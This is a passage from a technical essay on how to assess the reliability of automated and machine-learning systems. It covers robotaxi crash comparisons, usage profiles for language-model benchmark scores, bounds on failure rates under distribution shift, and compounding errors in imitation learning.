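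Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. The sorting does involve judgement, but at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes rather than 64. The researchers would have had to overlook more than two thirds of those 203 crashes to produce the whole difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for a count of 64 runs from about 49 to 82.

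A further objection, which Jacobs raises in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, is that the human average includes people who are distracted, tired or impaired, so the comparison may not show how Waymo does against an attentive, sober driver. Waymo itself sought a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver" in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It now replies that its published comparison measures the effect on current road safety, which includes bad drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. For attentive, sober drivers to have an injury rate as low as Waymo's, impaired and inattentive driving would have to account for at least 82% of human injury crashes.

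Researchers have also compared driverless cars with two narrower groups of drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to insurance data from 25.3 million Waymo miles summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than those drivers, but Cruise, another driverless taxi company, had a significantly higher one. Because the two companies' rates fell on opposite sides of the human rate, "driverless cars" is a poor reference class for either.

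Many driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes above a severity threshold across all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of those in which the driverless car had a passenger, and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, are also down by 82%. The airbag figure is strong evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate by the ratio of 44 to 28 gives about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Jang warns that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

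The type of crash also makes a large difference. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Jang's analysis suggests that the driverless car is usually the one struck in rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12% as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

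None of these rates covers freeways, where Waymo still has too few miles for a comparison, or snowy roads, which are rare in the cities where it now operates. The 271.3 million miles also span many software releases. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less certain results, so the published rate is an average over versions, including some no longer in use.

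## How does the figure change with the way the system is used?

A carmaker determines how often its braking function fails on each kind of demand, but the frequency of each kind depends on how customers use their cars. Two people with identical cars can therefore face different failure probabilities. Reliability engineers describe this use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand a system receives and how often each occurs.

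### From a list of demands to a failure rate

John Musa explained the method to software engineers in a 1993 article, "Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering". The engineers list the kinds of demand, estimate how often each will occur, and then run their tests in the same proportions. If kind k makes up a share f_k of all demands and the system fails on a share p_k of them, the failure probability is

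p = Σ f_k · p_k

This is the same weighted sum as for the group of flatbed trailers, except that the weights now describe a particular user. Suppose the braking function has the following failure rates, and two of its owners have the following profiles:

| Kind of demand | Failures per million demands | Commuter's share | Night courier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead in daylight | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
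| Pedestrian or cyclist in daylight | 1 | 15% | 10% |
| Any obstacle in the dark | 5 | 5% | 70% |

The commuter's car fails on 0.56 demands per million and the courier's on 3.64, although both run the same software. Only the commuter's car meets a requirement of 10^-6 failures per demand. If the maker sells only to these two kinds of driver, its cars meet the requirement on average as long as couriers account for less than a seventh of all demands.

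When testing is in proportion to use, the share of failed tests estimates p directly, but only for that usage profile. Three million independent tests in the commuter's proportions include only 150,000 in the dark. If none of the three million fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10^-6 on the commuter's p. The courier would need a separate calculation or test.

The formula also assumes that both drivers have the same failure rate within each kind of situation. That would be wrong if the commuter's dark roads had street lighting and the courier's did not. The engineers would then have to split "any obstacle in the dark" into two kinds. If they leave a situation off the list, the formula gives it no weight and they run no tests for it.

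### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

Many of the faults in Adams's IBM study caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years, but that interval depends on how customers use the product. A fault that appears only when someone prints a report of more than a thousand pages might take millennia to cause a failure in a typical office but could cause one every week in an archive.

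Removing faults therefore requires different test cases from those needed to estimate p. Zhao calls these two activities debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares them to driving lessons and a driving exam. An instructor repeats the manoeuvres that the learner finds difficult, while an examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving and may well discover fewer weaknesses.

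The same tests can be used to find faults and to estimate the failure rate in actual use if the testers correct for the way they chose the cases. Suppose 5% of a system's demands are difficult, but the testers run 1,000 difficult cases and 1,000 easy ones. The system fails on 100 of the difficult cases and 5 of the easy ones. The raw failure rate is 5.25%, but the estimate for actual use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or just under 1%. This correction works only for the kinds of demand that the testers tried.

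Many benchmarks for language models consist of deliberately difficult tasks, which makes them closer to debug testing. Such benchmarks can rank two models in the wrong order for a particular user. Suppose model A fails on 40% of hard tasks and 1% of ordinary ones, while model B fails on 30% and 2%. B does better on a benchmark of hard tasks, but for a user with one hard task in fifty, A fails 1.8% of the time and B 2.6%. A fails less often than B for any user with fewer than one hard task in eleven.

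### GPT-4o on two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied operational profiles to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They defined reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated profile. They cleared the conversation after each task to keep the tasks independent.

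One of their models was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. For a user with nine BoolQ questions to every RACE-H question, the failure rate is

0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 44.8% ≈ 12.7%

With the proportions reversed, it is

0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 44.8% ≈ 41.2%

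The difference between the two users grows with the number of tasks. The first user has about a 26% chance of getting through ten tasks without a failure, and the second has about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, so its failure rate only rises from 10.6% for the first user to 15.4% for the second. A buyer who doesn't know the future mix of tasks has good reason to prefer a model with scores this even.

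These mixes are illustrative, since nobody measured how often real users ask either kind of question. The 55.2% is also somewhat uncertain. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on RACE-H, and the paper's table of scores ranks it above GPT-4o on that test, but the paper's description of a graph ranks GPT-4o higher.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they set their default profile by the sizes of the datasets. This gave the two reading tests together 85% of the weight and the two programming tests 15%. Sonnet 4.5 fails on about 19% of tasks with these weights, 33% with equal weights for all four tests, and about 52% for someone who only writes programs. The researchers warn that dataset sizes are not a suitable profile for real deployments.

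A wrong profile does not always cause a large error. In one simulation, the true success rate was 58.6%. A simple Bayesian method with large samples estimated 59.3% with the correct profile and 59.1% with dataset sizes as the profile. The errors in the weights evidently almost cancelled out, but an assessor can't count on that without knowing how failure rates vary between kinds of input.

### One request in many wordings

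Zhao argues that reliability belongs to a model and a user together, and that the mix of tasks is only part of the reason. Users also word the same request differently. A calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum, but a language model may answer two equivalent requests differently. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution, K_u(x | d), which is how often user population u expresses demand d as the exact input x. Combined with q(x), the probability that input x leads to a failing answer, this gives

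p_u = Σ_d P_u(d) · Σ_x K_u(x | d) · q(x)

where P_u(d) is the operational profile.

Suppose two groups of customers contact a support service only about billing disputes. The model fails on 1% of disputes described in full sentences and 6% of those described in hurried fragments. Its failure rate is 1.25% for the first group, which writes 95% of its messages in full sentences, and 5.75% for the second, which writes only 5% that way. A profile that listed only "billing dispute" would be identical for both groups.

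Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point difference between prompt formats, which shows that wording can matter a great deal. As Zhao points out, the difference doesn't measure how many failures wording causes in practice, because that depends on which formats people use. If the assessor tests a random sample of real messages, the wordings already occur at their natural frequencies, so a further correction for wording would count its effect twice.

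Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that in three families of language models, the versions adapted to follow instructions were right more often but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Someone who can easily look up the answer elsewhere may prefer a model that declines when unsure, while someone without an alternative may count every refusal as a failure.

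This argument is difficult to apply because the more narrowly an assessor defines the user, the less data there is about that user. In Zhao's example, "the user" is a whole population of customers. Zhao suggests that estimates for small groups could draw on data from larger ones, but concedes that privacy limits and selective feedback may leave several different models consistent with the records. In such cases, the assessor may have to conclude that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's framework as a whole.

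### Dividing the input space into cells

For image classifiers, there is a more developed method for combining a profile with small variations in the input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, demonstrated it on a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green signals. The task is to put an upper bound on the probability that a trained classifier mislabels the next point. The method has four steps:

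1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest points with different labels were about 0.004 apart, so the researchers used 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. Estimate how often an input falls in each cell. They used kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills up. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share of use.
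3. Estimate the misclassification rate in each cell by drawing random points from it and counting the wrong labels. The correct label comes from the recorded points in the cell. If there are none, the classifier's own majority answer serves as the correct label. Any cell that contains points of both classes gets a rate of 1.
4. Multiply each cell's rate by its share of use and add up the results. The uncertainties of the two estimates combine into a variance, which gives an upper confidence bound.

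Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on two artificial datasets and, with changes, on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object).

| | Error on test data | Average over cells, ignoring use | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
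| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens challenge, the weighted rate is higher than the unweighted one because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. On MNIST, the weighting lowers the rate because the classifier does better in the cells that carry the most weight in use.

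For the first two datasets, the weighted rate is far below the error on the test data. This is suspicious because the method assumes that the data represent actual use, in which case the test error estimates the same probability directly. The treatment of empty cells may be one cause. If the classifier gets nearly every point in an empty cell wrong, its majority answer becomes the "correct" label and the cell appears nearly perfect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about empty cells is strong if the classifier performs worse than chance in some regions.

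The confidence bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens challenge, the paper gives a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. With that variance, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0088. The published bound is correct only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation.

### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range into just light and dark would create 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network that summarises each MNIST image in 8 numbers and each CIFAR10 image in 16, and estimated the density of use in this smaller space. They tested only the cells with the most use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR10 calculation would take about 43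 hours if done one cell at a time.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaced the most-used cells with a random sample of the collected images. They measured the misclassification rate among slightly altered versions of each sampled image, then averaged these rates, giving more weight to images from denser parts of the smaller space. This weighting seems to count the profile twice, because common kinds of image already appear more often in the collection. If one kind made up 90% of use and another, equally varied kind made up 10%, the first would get about 99% of the weight.

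Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained on deliberately altered images to make them more robust. On CIFAR10, this training raised the error on test data from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the failure probability that their method estimated. Which classifier is more reliable depends on whether real inputs look more like the original photographs or the altered ones. The same question arises for wording with K_u.

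Both papers acknowledge unsolved problems. Training data often contain equal numbers of each class rather than the proportions found in use, although engineers can estimate a profile from unlabelled records. The papers assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, but real variations, such as changes in lighting, may not be. They also treat the estimates for different cells as independent, which is hard to justify. According to Zhao and colleagues, the inherent difficulties of assessing such classifiers include building accurate profiles in high dimensions, obtaining reliable labels and sampling small regions without bias.

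### When the frequencies are uncertain

An assessor who can't justify a single profile can use a range of profiles, which gives a range of failure rates. Suppose a user of GPT-4o expects between 70% and 90% of questions to resemble BoolQ and the rest to resemble RACE-H. The failure rate is then between 12.7% and 19.8%. With more than two kinds of demand, the worst case is the profile that gives the kinds with the highest failure rates as much weight as the ranges allow.

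The ranges can come from a usage log. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for a log of M demands, of which m are of kind k:

m / (M + s) ≤ expected share of kind k ≤ (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s is the weight of the assessor's prior opinion, measured in imaginary demands. The lower limit comes from assuming that none of the imaginary demands are of kind k, and the upper limit from assuming that they all are. With s = 2, a log with 2 night demands out of 8 gives a range of 20% to 40%, and a log with 20 out of 98 gives 20% to 22%. The second range understates the total uncertainty about the share because it covers only the choice of prior opinion. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 98 runs from about 14% to 29%.

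Tunctürk and colleagues did not apply this formula because they had no usage log. They studied a system that looks up a chemical in the European Chemicals Agency's database and reports its official hazard statements. Three language models read the same saved page and then vote on each statement. The researchers submitted each of nine substances to each model ten times. They assumed a usage profile in which 20% of requests concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% concern substances with several. These categories work in a test with known answers but can't be used to sort real requests, because the number of statements is part of the answer the system has to find. Sorting real requests would require a feature visible in the request itself, such as the size of the molecule.

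None of the models failed on the substances with a single statement. On the others, GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 7 in 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 30 in 70. The failure probability calculated from these results was between 3.6% and 6.2% for the voting system, against 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. The voting estimate was pessimistic, since the vote went wrong in only one of 90 runs. Even so, voting was not clearly more reliable than using GPT-5-mini alone, though it did protect the system from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's failures.

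Tunctürk and colleagues tested how much the profile mattered by varying the share of single-statement substances between 5% and 35%. The range for the voting system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, to run from about 2.9% to 6.7%. They conclude that, for this illustrative set of profiles, limited evidence about the models adds more to the uncertainty than limited evidence about use.

The evidence about the models is even weaker than those ranges suggest, because the calculation treats ten submissions of one substance as ten independent demands. All seven of Gemini's failures, for example, came from a single substance. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the range for the voting system became 4.8% to 40.7%. A better usage log would hardly have narrowed that range, because there were only nine substances.

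## What survives when deployment differs from the test?

An operational profile deals with shifts that engineers can describe, such as a courier who drives mostly at night. Often, though, they know only that deployment will differ somewhat from the test. They can then ask how high the failure rate could go if the difference stays within some limit. Suppose the braking function's failure probability p under the reference distribution P is exactly 10^-6. As before, its failure rate in deployment is q = Σ Q(x) · fail(x). The highest possible q depends heavily on how the engineers measure the difference between P and Q.

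### Four ways to limit the shift

The density ratio w(x) = Q(x) / P(x) is how many times more likely situation x is in deployment than under the reference distribution. If it never exceeds W, then

q = Σ P(x) · w(x) · fail(x) ≤ W · p

With W = 10, the failure rate in deployment is at most 10^-5.

The total variation distance d is the largest change in the probability of any set of situations. The failing situations are one such set, so

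q ≤ p + d

With d = 0.01, q can reach about 1%. This happens if the situations in which the system fails were almost absent from the test but make up 1% of deployment. The other 99% of driving can look just as it did in the test.

The chi-square divergence c is the variance of the density ratio under the reference distribution. The ratio averages 1, so its square averages 1 + c, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

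q ≤ √((1 + c) · p)

With c = 1, this is about 0.14%. Subtracting the average before applying the inequality gives a tighter limit, p + √(c · p · (1 − p)), or 0.10%, which some deployment distributions reach. In that worst case, the failing situations become about 1,000 times more common than in testing. They are so rare in testing that only an increase this large uses up the permitted variance (10^-6 × 1,000² = 1).

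The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is the average of ln w(x) over deployment situations. Sorting all situations into failures and successes cannot increase D, so

q · ln(q / p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) ≤ D

With D = 0.1, q can be as high as 1.2%. The failing situations are then 12,000 times more common than in the test, but D depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 9.4. If the engineers reverse the direction and average ln(P(x) / Q(x)) over the reference distribution, the same limit of 0.1 allows a failure rate of 9.5%.

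Making the network a thousand times more reliable in the test helps very unequally:

| Limit on the shift | Highest q if p = 10^-6 | Highest q if p = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Total variation distance 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Chi-square divergence 1 | 0.10% | 0.0032% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% |

Only a limit on the density ratio carries the whole improvement over to deployment. The other measures can also keep a tiny failure probability tiny, but only if the permitted shift is tiny too. To keep q below 10^-5 with the total variation bound, the engineers would have to show that no set of situations increases in probability by more than nine in a million.

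A density ratio limit of W = 10 covers every group that makes up at least a tenth of the reference distribution. For a group with share w_g, W is 1 / w_g, so the bound Wp on the failure rate is the earlier p / w_g. No finite W covers the country where snow falls in 1% of the situations that call for braking, because the test contained no snow and the density ratio there is infinite. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite too. The total variation distance is 0.01, but that allows a failure rate of 1%, which is what the car had.

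### Situations that were not in the test

Suppose a fraction e of deployment consists of new situations, and the network fails in half of them. The rest of deployment looks like the test. Then

q = (1 − e) · p + e / 2

If e is one in a thousand, q is about 0.0005, whether p is 10^-6 or 10^-12. The new situations would add less than 10^-6 to the failure rate only if they made up less than two in a million of all situations.

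The maker could look for new situations in a log of real driving. By the same calculation as the rule of three, the log needs about 3/e independent demands to have a 95% chance of including a kind of situation with frequency e. That is about 3,000 demands for a kind that occurs once in a thousand demands, and 1.5 million for one that occurs twice in a million. Somebody must also recognise the situation as new, and seeing it once gives almost no information about how often the network fails in it.

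Many rare kinds of demand are together harder to find than one common kind. If a thousand new kinds each make up one demand in a million, a log of 10,000 demands will include about ten of them and miss about 990. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the total frequency of the missing kinds, an idea he credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the share of logged demands whose kind appears exactly once. Here that is 10 out of 10,000, or 0.001, close to the true value of 0.00099. The estimate doesn't identify the missing kinds, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into kinds.

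### Reweighting old tests

If the engineers know the density ratio, they can use old test results to estimate the failure rate in a new setting. This is called importance weighting, and the earlier correction for deliberately difficult test cases was a simple example. Each test counts w(x) times:

estimated q = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · fail(xᵢ)

If no test fails, the estimated failure probability is zero whatever the weights are, so a very reliable system needs an upper bound instead. One way to get a bound is to keep each test with probability w(x) / W. The tests that remain are a random sample from the deployment distribution, and on average there are n / W of them. With W = 10, 3 million failure-free tests leave about 300,000, and the rule of three gives a bound of 10^-5. A bound of 10^-6 for deployment would take 30 million failure-free tests.

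The weights for whole camera images are very hard to estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions a simpler option, weighting broad slices of the data that matter to the model's errors. It also points out that such methods usually assume that only the inputs shift and the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Suppose a faulty update makes a car's distance sensor report feet instead of metres. A reading of 30 now means a vehicle nine metres away, so the response that was right in the old tests is now wrong, and no weighting of the old results can reveal this.

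Importance weighting also fails for conditions that the test rarely or never included. If one of 3 million tests included snow, and snow makes up 1% of deployment, that test gets a weight of 30,000. The estimated failure rate is then 1% if the network failed that test and close to zero if it passed. If no test included snow, there is no result to reweight. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats missing inputs ("support shift") and changed answers ("input-output relation shift") as separate experimental conditions.

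### A bound with a term that nobody can observe

The total variation bound needs no weights, but d is just as hard to establish. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every conceivable set of situations. They therefore start from a class H of classifiers and consider only the sets on which two members of H disagree. Their divergence, d_HΔH, is twice the largest change in the probability of such a set. Leaving out sampling error, they prove that

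q ≤ p + ½ · d_HΔH + λ

where λ is the lowest total error, summed over the two distributions, that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares the tested classifier with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, the tested classifier's error is at most h*'s error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment is at most ½ · d_HΔH higher than in the test, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

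Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs from both settings, but an enormous number of them. For a very simple class, with a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of 10, a million inputs from each setting still leave a sampling term of 6.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that term to 10^-6 would take about 10^16 inputs.

More data of this kind does not help with λ, because λ depends on the correct answers in deployment. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls it "non-estimable" without labels from deployment, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also finds that estimating this part of such bounds usually requires some of those labels. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the correct answers follow the same rule in both settings and H contains that rule. The first condition is plausible for obstacles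 on a road. The second would mean that H contains a perfect braking network. Even to show that λ is below 10^-6, the engineers would need to show that some network in H fails less than once in a million demands in deployment. With enough data to do that, they could test the car's own network directly.

Ben-David and colleagues wanted to know when a spam filter trained on one group's email could work for a new user. An uncertainty of a few percentage points matters much less for that use.

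### How much shift to allow for

Distributionally robust evaluation finds the highest failure rate across a set of possible deployment distributions. The four bounds above are examples, each with a different kind of set. Somebody has to choose the size of the set, and that choice can determine whether the system meets a safety limit. If p is 4 × 10^-7, the car meets a limit of 10^-6 with W = 2 and may exceed it with W = 3.

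The test results don't determine W. Engineers could measure past shifts, for example between cities or between years, and allow for the largest, but these measurements would be estimates from samples, and the next shift might be larger. A set described in ordinary terms is easier to defend. A carmaker can check from its customers' logs whether night driving ever exceeds 40% of demands, but hardly anyone could say whether a hard winter amounts to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. The ranges of usage profiles in the previous section form such a set, although they cover only the kinds of demand on the list.

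The maker can also restrict deployment to fit the test. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a bound on a classifier's error to calculate the whole system's hazard rate. Because such a bound assumes the data match the intended operating conditions, they want the classifier to work only within an "applicability domain" and to abstain elsewhere. The paper reports no experiments, and the method's success depends on recognising inputs from outside that domain. If a snow detector misses one snowy demand in a hundred and the network fails on all of those, the country where 1% of demands are snowy still has a failure rate of about 10^-4.

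### When the system causes the shift

The braking function has little influence on which obstacle it meets next, but a network that steers has far more. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the camera shows a view that was rare when careful people drove, so the training data contain few examples of how to steer back.

This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions. Let ε be the share of steps on which the network departs from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that over T steps, the network can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, compared with Tε if the steps were independent. If the network never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about T²ε / 2, because each step carries a risk of about ε and a first mistake can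 lead to mistakes on all the remaining steps.

Suppose a steering network makes 30 decisions a second and ε is 10^-6. In one minute, or 1,800 steps, it would make an average of 0.0018 mistakes if they were independent, and about 1.6 if it never recovered from its first mistake. Over ten minutes, the average would be 0.018 with independent mistakes and about 160 without recovery, so making the drive ten times as long multiplies the compounding mistakes by about a hundred.

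Even when mistakes compound, the chance of making at least one in the minute is at most Tε, or 0.18%, provided the expert always responds to the same situation in the same way. Until its first mistake, the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has met only the kinds of situation the expert meets. An engineer who counts any departure from the expert as a failed drive can therefore safely multiply ε by T. Compounding matters if the engineer is counting the number of mistakes, or hoped the car would recover from most of them.

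The same thing can happen with text. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula from an earlier example by Kääriäinen. In that example, a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but must later predict from its own outputs. Under the formula, a model with a 0.1% error rate in training can make about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000 items, instead of the one expected from its training error rate.

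Their remedy, DAgger, trains the network on situations it reaches itself. The network acts, the expert marks the right action at each point, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain. If one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the network's own situations. If the expert could recover from any steering mistake within 30 steps, the extra cost for the one-minute drive would be at most 0.054. If a mistake can put the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows quadratically with T again.

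Later work showed that plain imitation does better under certain conditions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed whole trajectories instead of single steps and proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. This requires the logarithmic loss as the training objective, one policy for all steps, and an expert who acts predictably and whom the network could in principle copy exactly. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall as a share of the possible reward did not grow with the length of the episode. The T²ε limit still applies for an assessor who knows only the measured ε, because the new result is based on the number of demonstrations instead.

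Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T for broad classes of learning methods, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations. The exponential growth in errors is a worst case. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports robot experiments that varied how many actions a robot carries out before it looks again. Compounding errors significantly affected the results only with the smallest training set, which had 100 demonstrations.

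*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that errors in a language model's context lead to further errors, and that prompting models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Gemma 3 12B ran for longer before failing when it was given only the most recent turns, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. An error rate measured on correct conversation histories therefore underestimates the error rate on long tasks.

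### Predicting accuracy without labels

Worst-case bounds are often far above the actual failure rate, so researchers also try to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled inputs. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. If s is the share of shifted inputs, then

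accuracy = (1 − s) · accuracy on familiar inputs + s · accuracy on shifted inputs

The developers measure the two accuracies in advance on labelled data. To estimate s during use, they correct the share of flagged inputs for the detector's known errors:

s = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of shifted images, wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, and flags 30% of the images from a set of wildlife cameras. Then s, the estimated share of shifted images, is 25%. In the researchers' validation data for such cameras, accuracy was 87% on familiar images and 31% on shifted ones, so the estimated accuracy for this set is 73%, compared with the 87% an ordinary test report would give.

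The experiments simulated deployment with five datasets by mixing in shifted images at different rates. For the polyp images, which come from colonoscopies, a prediction counts as correct if the predicted and true outlines overlap enough. The last column shows the average of the best detector's success rates on familiar and shifted images.

| Dataset | Images | Accuracy on familiar test images | Accuracy on shifted images | Best detector |
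|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ (objects in various settings) | 230,000 | 94% | 24–27% | 90% |
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | 243,187 | 91% | 31% | 89% |
| Office-31 (different cameras) | 4,110 | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home (photos, art and clip art) | 15,500 | 40% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Polyps (different hospitals) | 1,323 | 87% | 33–74% | 75% |

The paper gives the typical error of its accuracy estimates as 1 to 10 percentage points in the abstract, 2 to 10 in the introduction and "upwards of 0.1" (10 points) in the conclusion. When shifts were frequent, the method was often at least ten times as accurate as assuming that nothing had changed, but it was usually no better when shifts were rare. It also did badly when a shift was fairly harmless, as with the product photos in Office-Home. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled examples of shifted data must resemble the shifts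 that occur in use. A carmaker that had not anticipated snow, for instance, would have no labelled examples of it.

Other methods rely on the model's own confidence, and their results vary widely. *ALSA* (2025) compared several of them on three variants of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Average errors ranged from 0.6 to 8.7 percentage points, and the best method differed by variant. One version of ALSA had the lowest error, 0.6 points, on newly collected images, but its error on artificially corrupted images was 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 for an older method. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), the simplest method's average error on rare classes ranged from 12 to 62 points, depending on which confidence score it used.

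According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a shift amplifies the biases in a model's outputs, which makes estimates based only on those outputs less reliable. Its method adds a second, general-purpose model and compares the two models' predictions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) instead reweights old data, and reports low errors under natural shifts where several competing methods did much worse. Both papers report that their own method outperformed the others, which is usual for papers that introduce a method.

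Even an error of 0.6 percentage points is 6,000 times the braking function's whole allowance of 10^-6. The correction for detector errors is also most fragile when shifts are rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is shifted and the detector's false alarm rate is 11% instead of the assumed 10%. The formula then gives an estimated share of shifted inputs of 1.3%, thirteen times the true share. If the false alarm rate is 9%, the estimate is negative.

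## What does a failure rate measured in simulation say about the real world?

Simulation lets a carmaker test its braking function in snow without waiting for winter. It can also cheaply supply the 3 million independent demands needed to support a claimed failure probability of 10^-6. But the result is a failure rate for simulated cameras, roads and people. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists "sim-to-real shift" among three causes of distribution shift. The report is referring to training data, which developers often simulate because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect. Simulated test data can differ from reality in the same way.

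### Three gaps

Suppose 10% of the simulator's demands occur at night, and the network fails on 4 per million demands at night and 0.5 per million in the daytime. The simulated failure rate is then 0.85 per million. Three separate errors could make the real rate higher or lower.

The simulator may draw scenarios with the wrong frequencies. The real failure rate is 1.55 per million demands if 30% of real demands occur at night, but 0.57 per million if only 2% do.

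The simulator may also model sensors, physics or other people's behaviour wrongly. Headlights on a wet windscreen might dazzle a real camera, an effect the simulator leaves out. On the other hand, the network might miss some simulated pedestrians only because their coats don't look like real fabric.

Finally, the simulator may use a different definition of failure from the requirement. It might record a failure only when the car hits someone, while the requirement also counts stops so late that a pedestrian has to jump aside. Or it might treat each pedestrian as a box slightly larger than a body, and so record some near misses as collisions.

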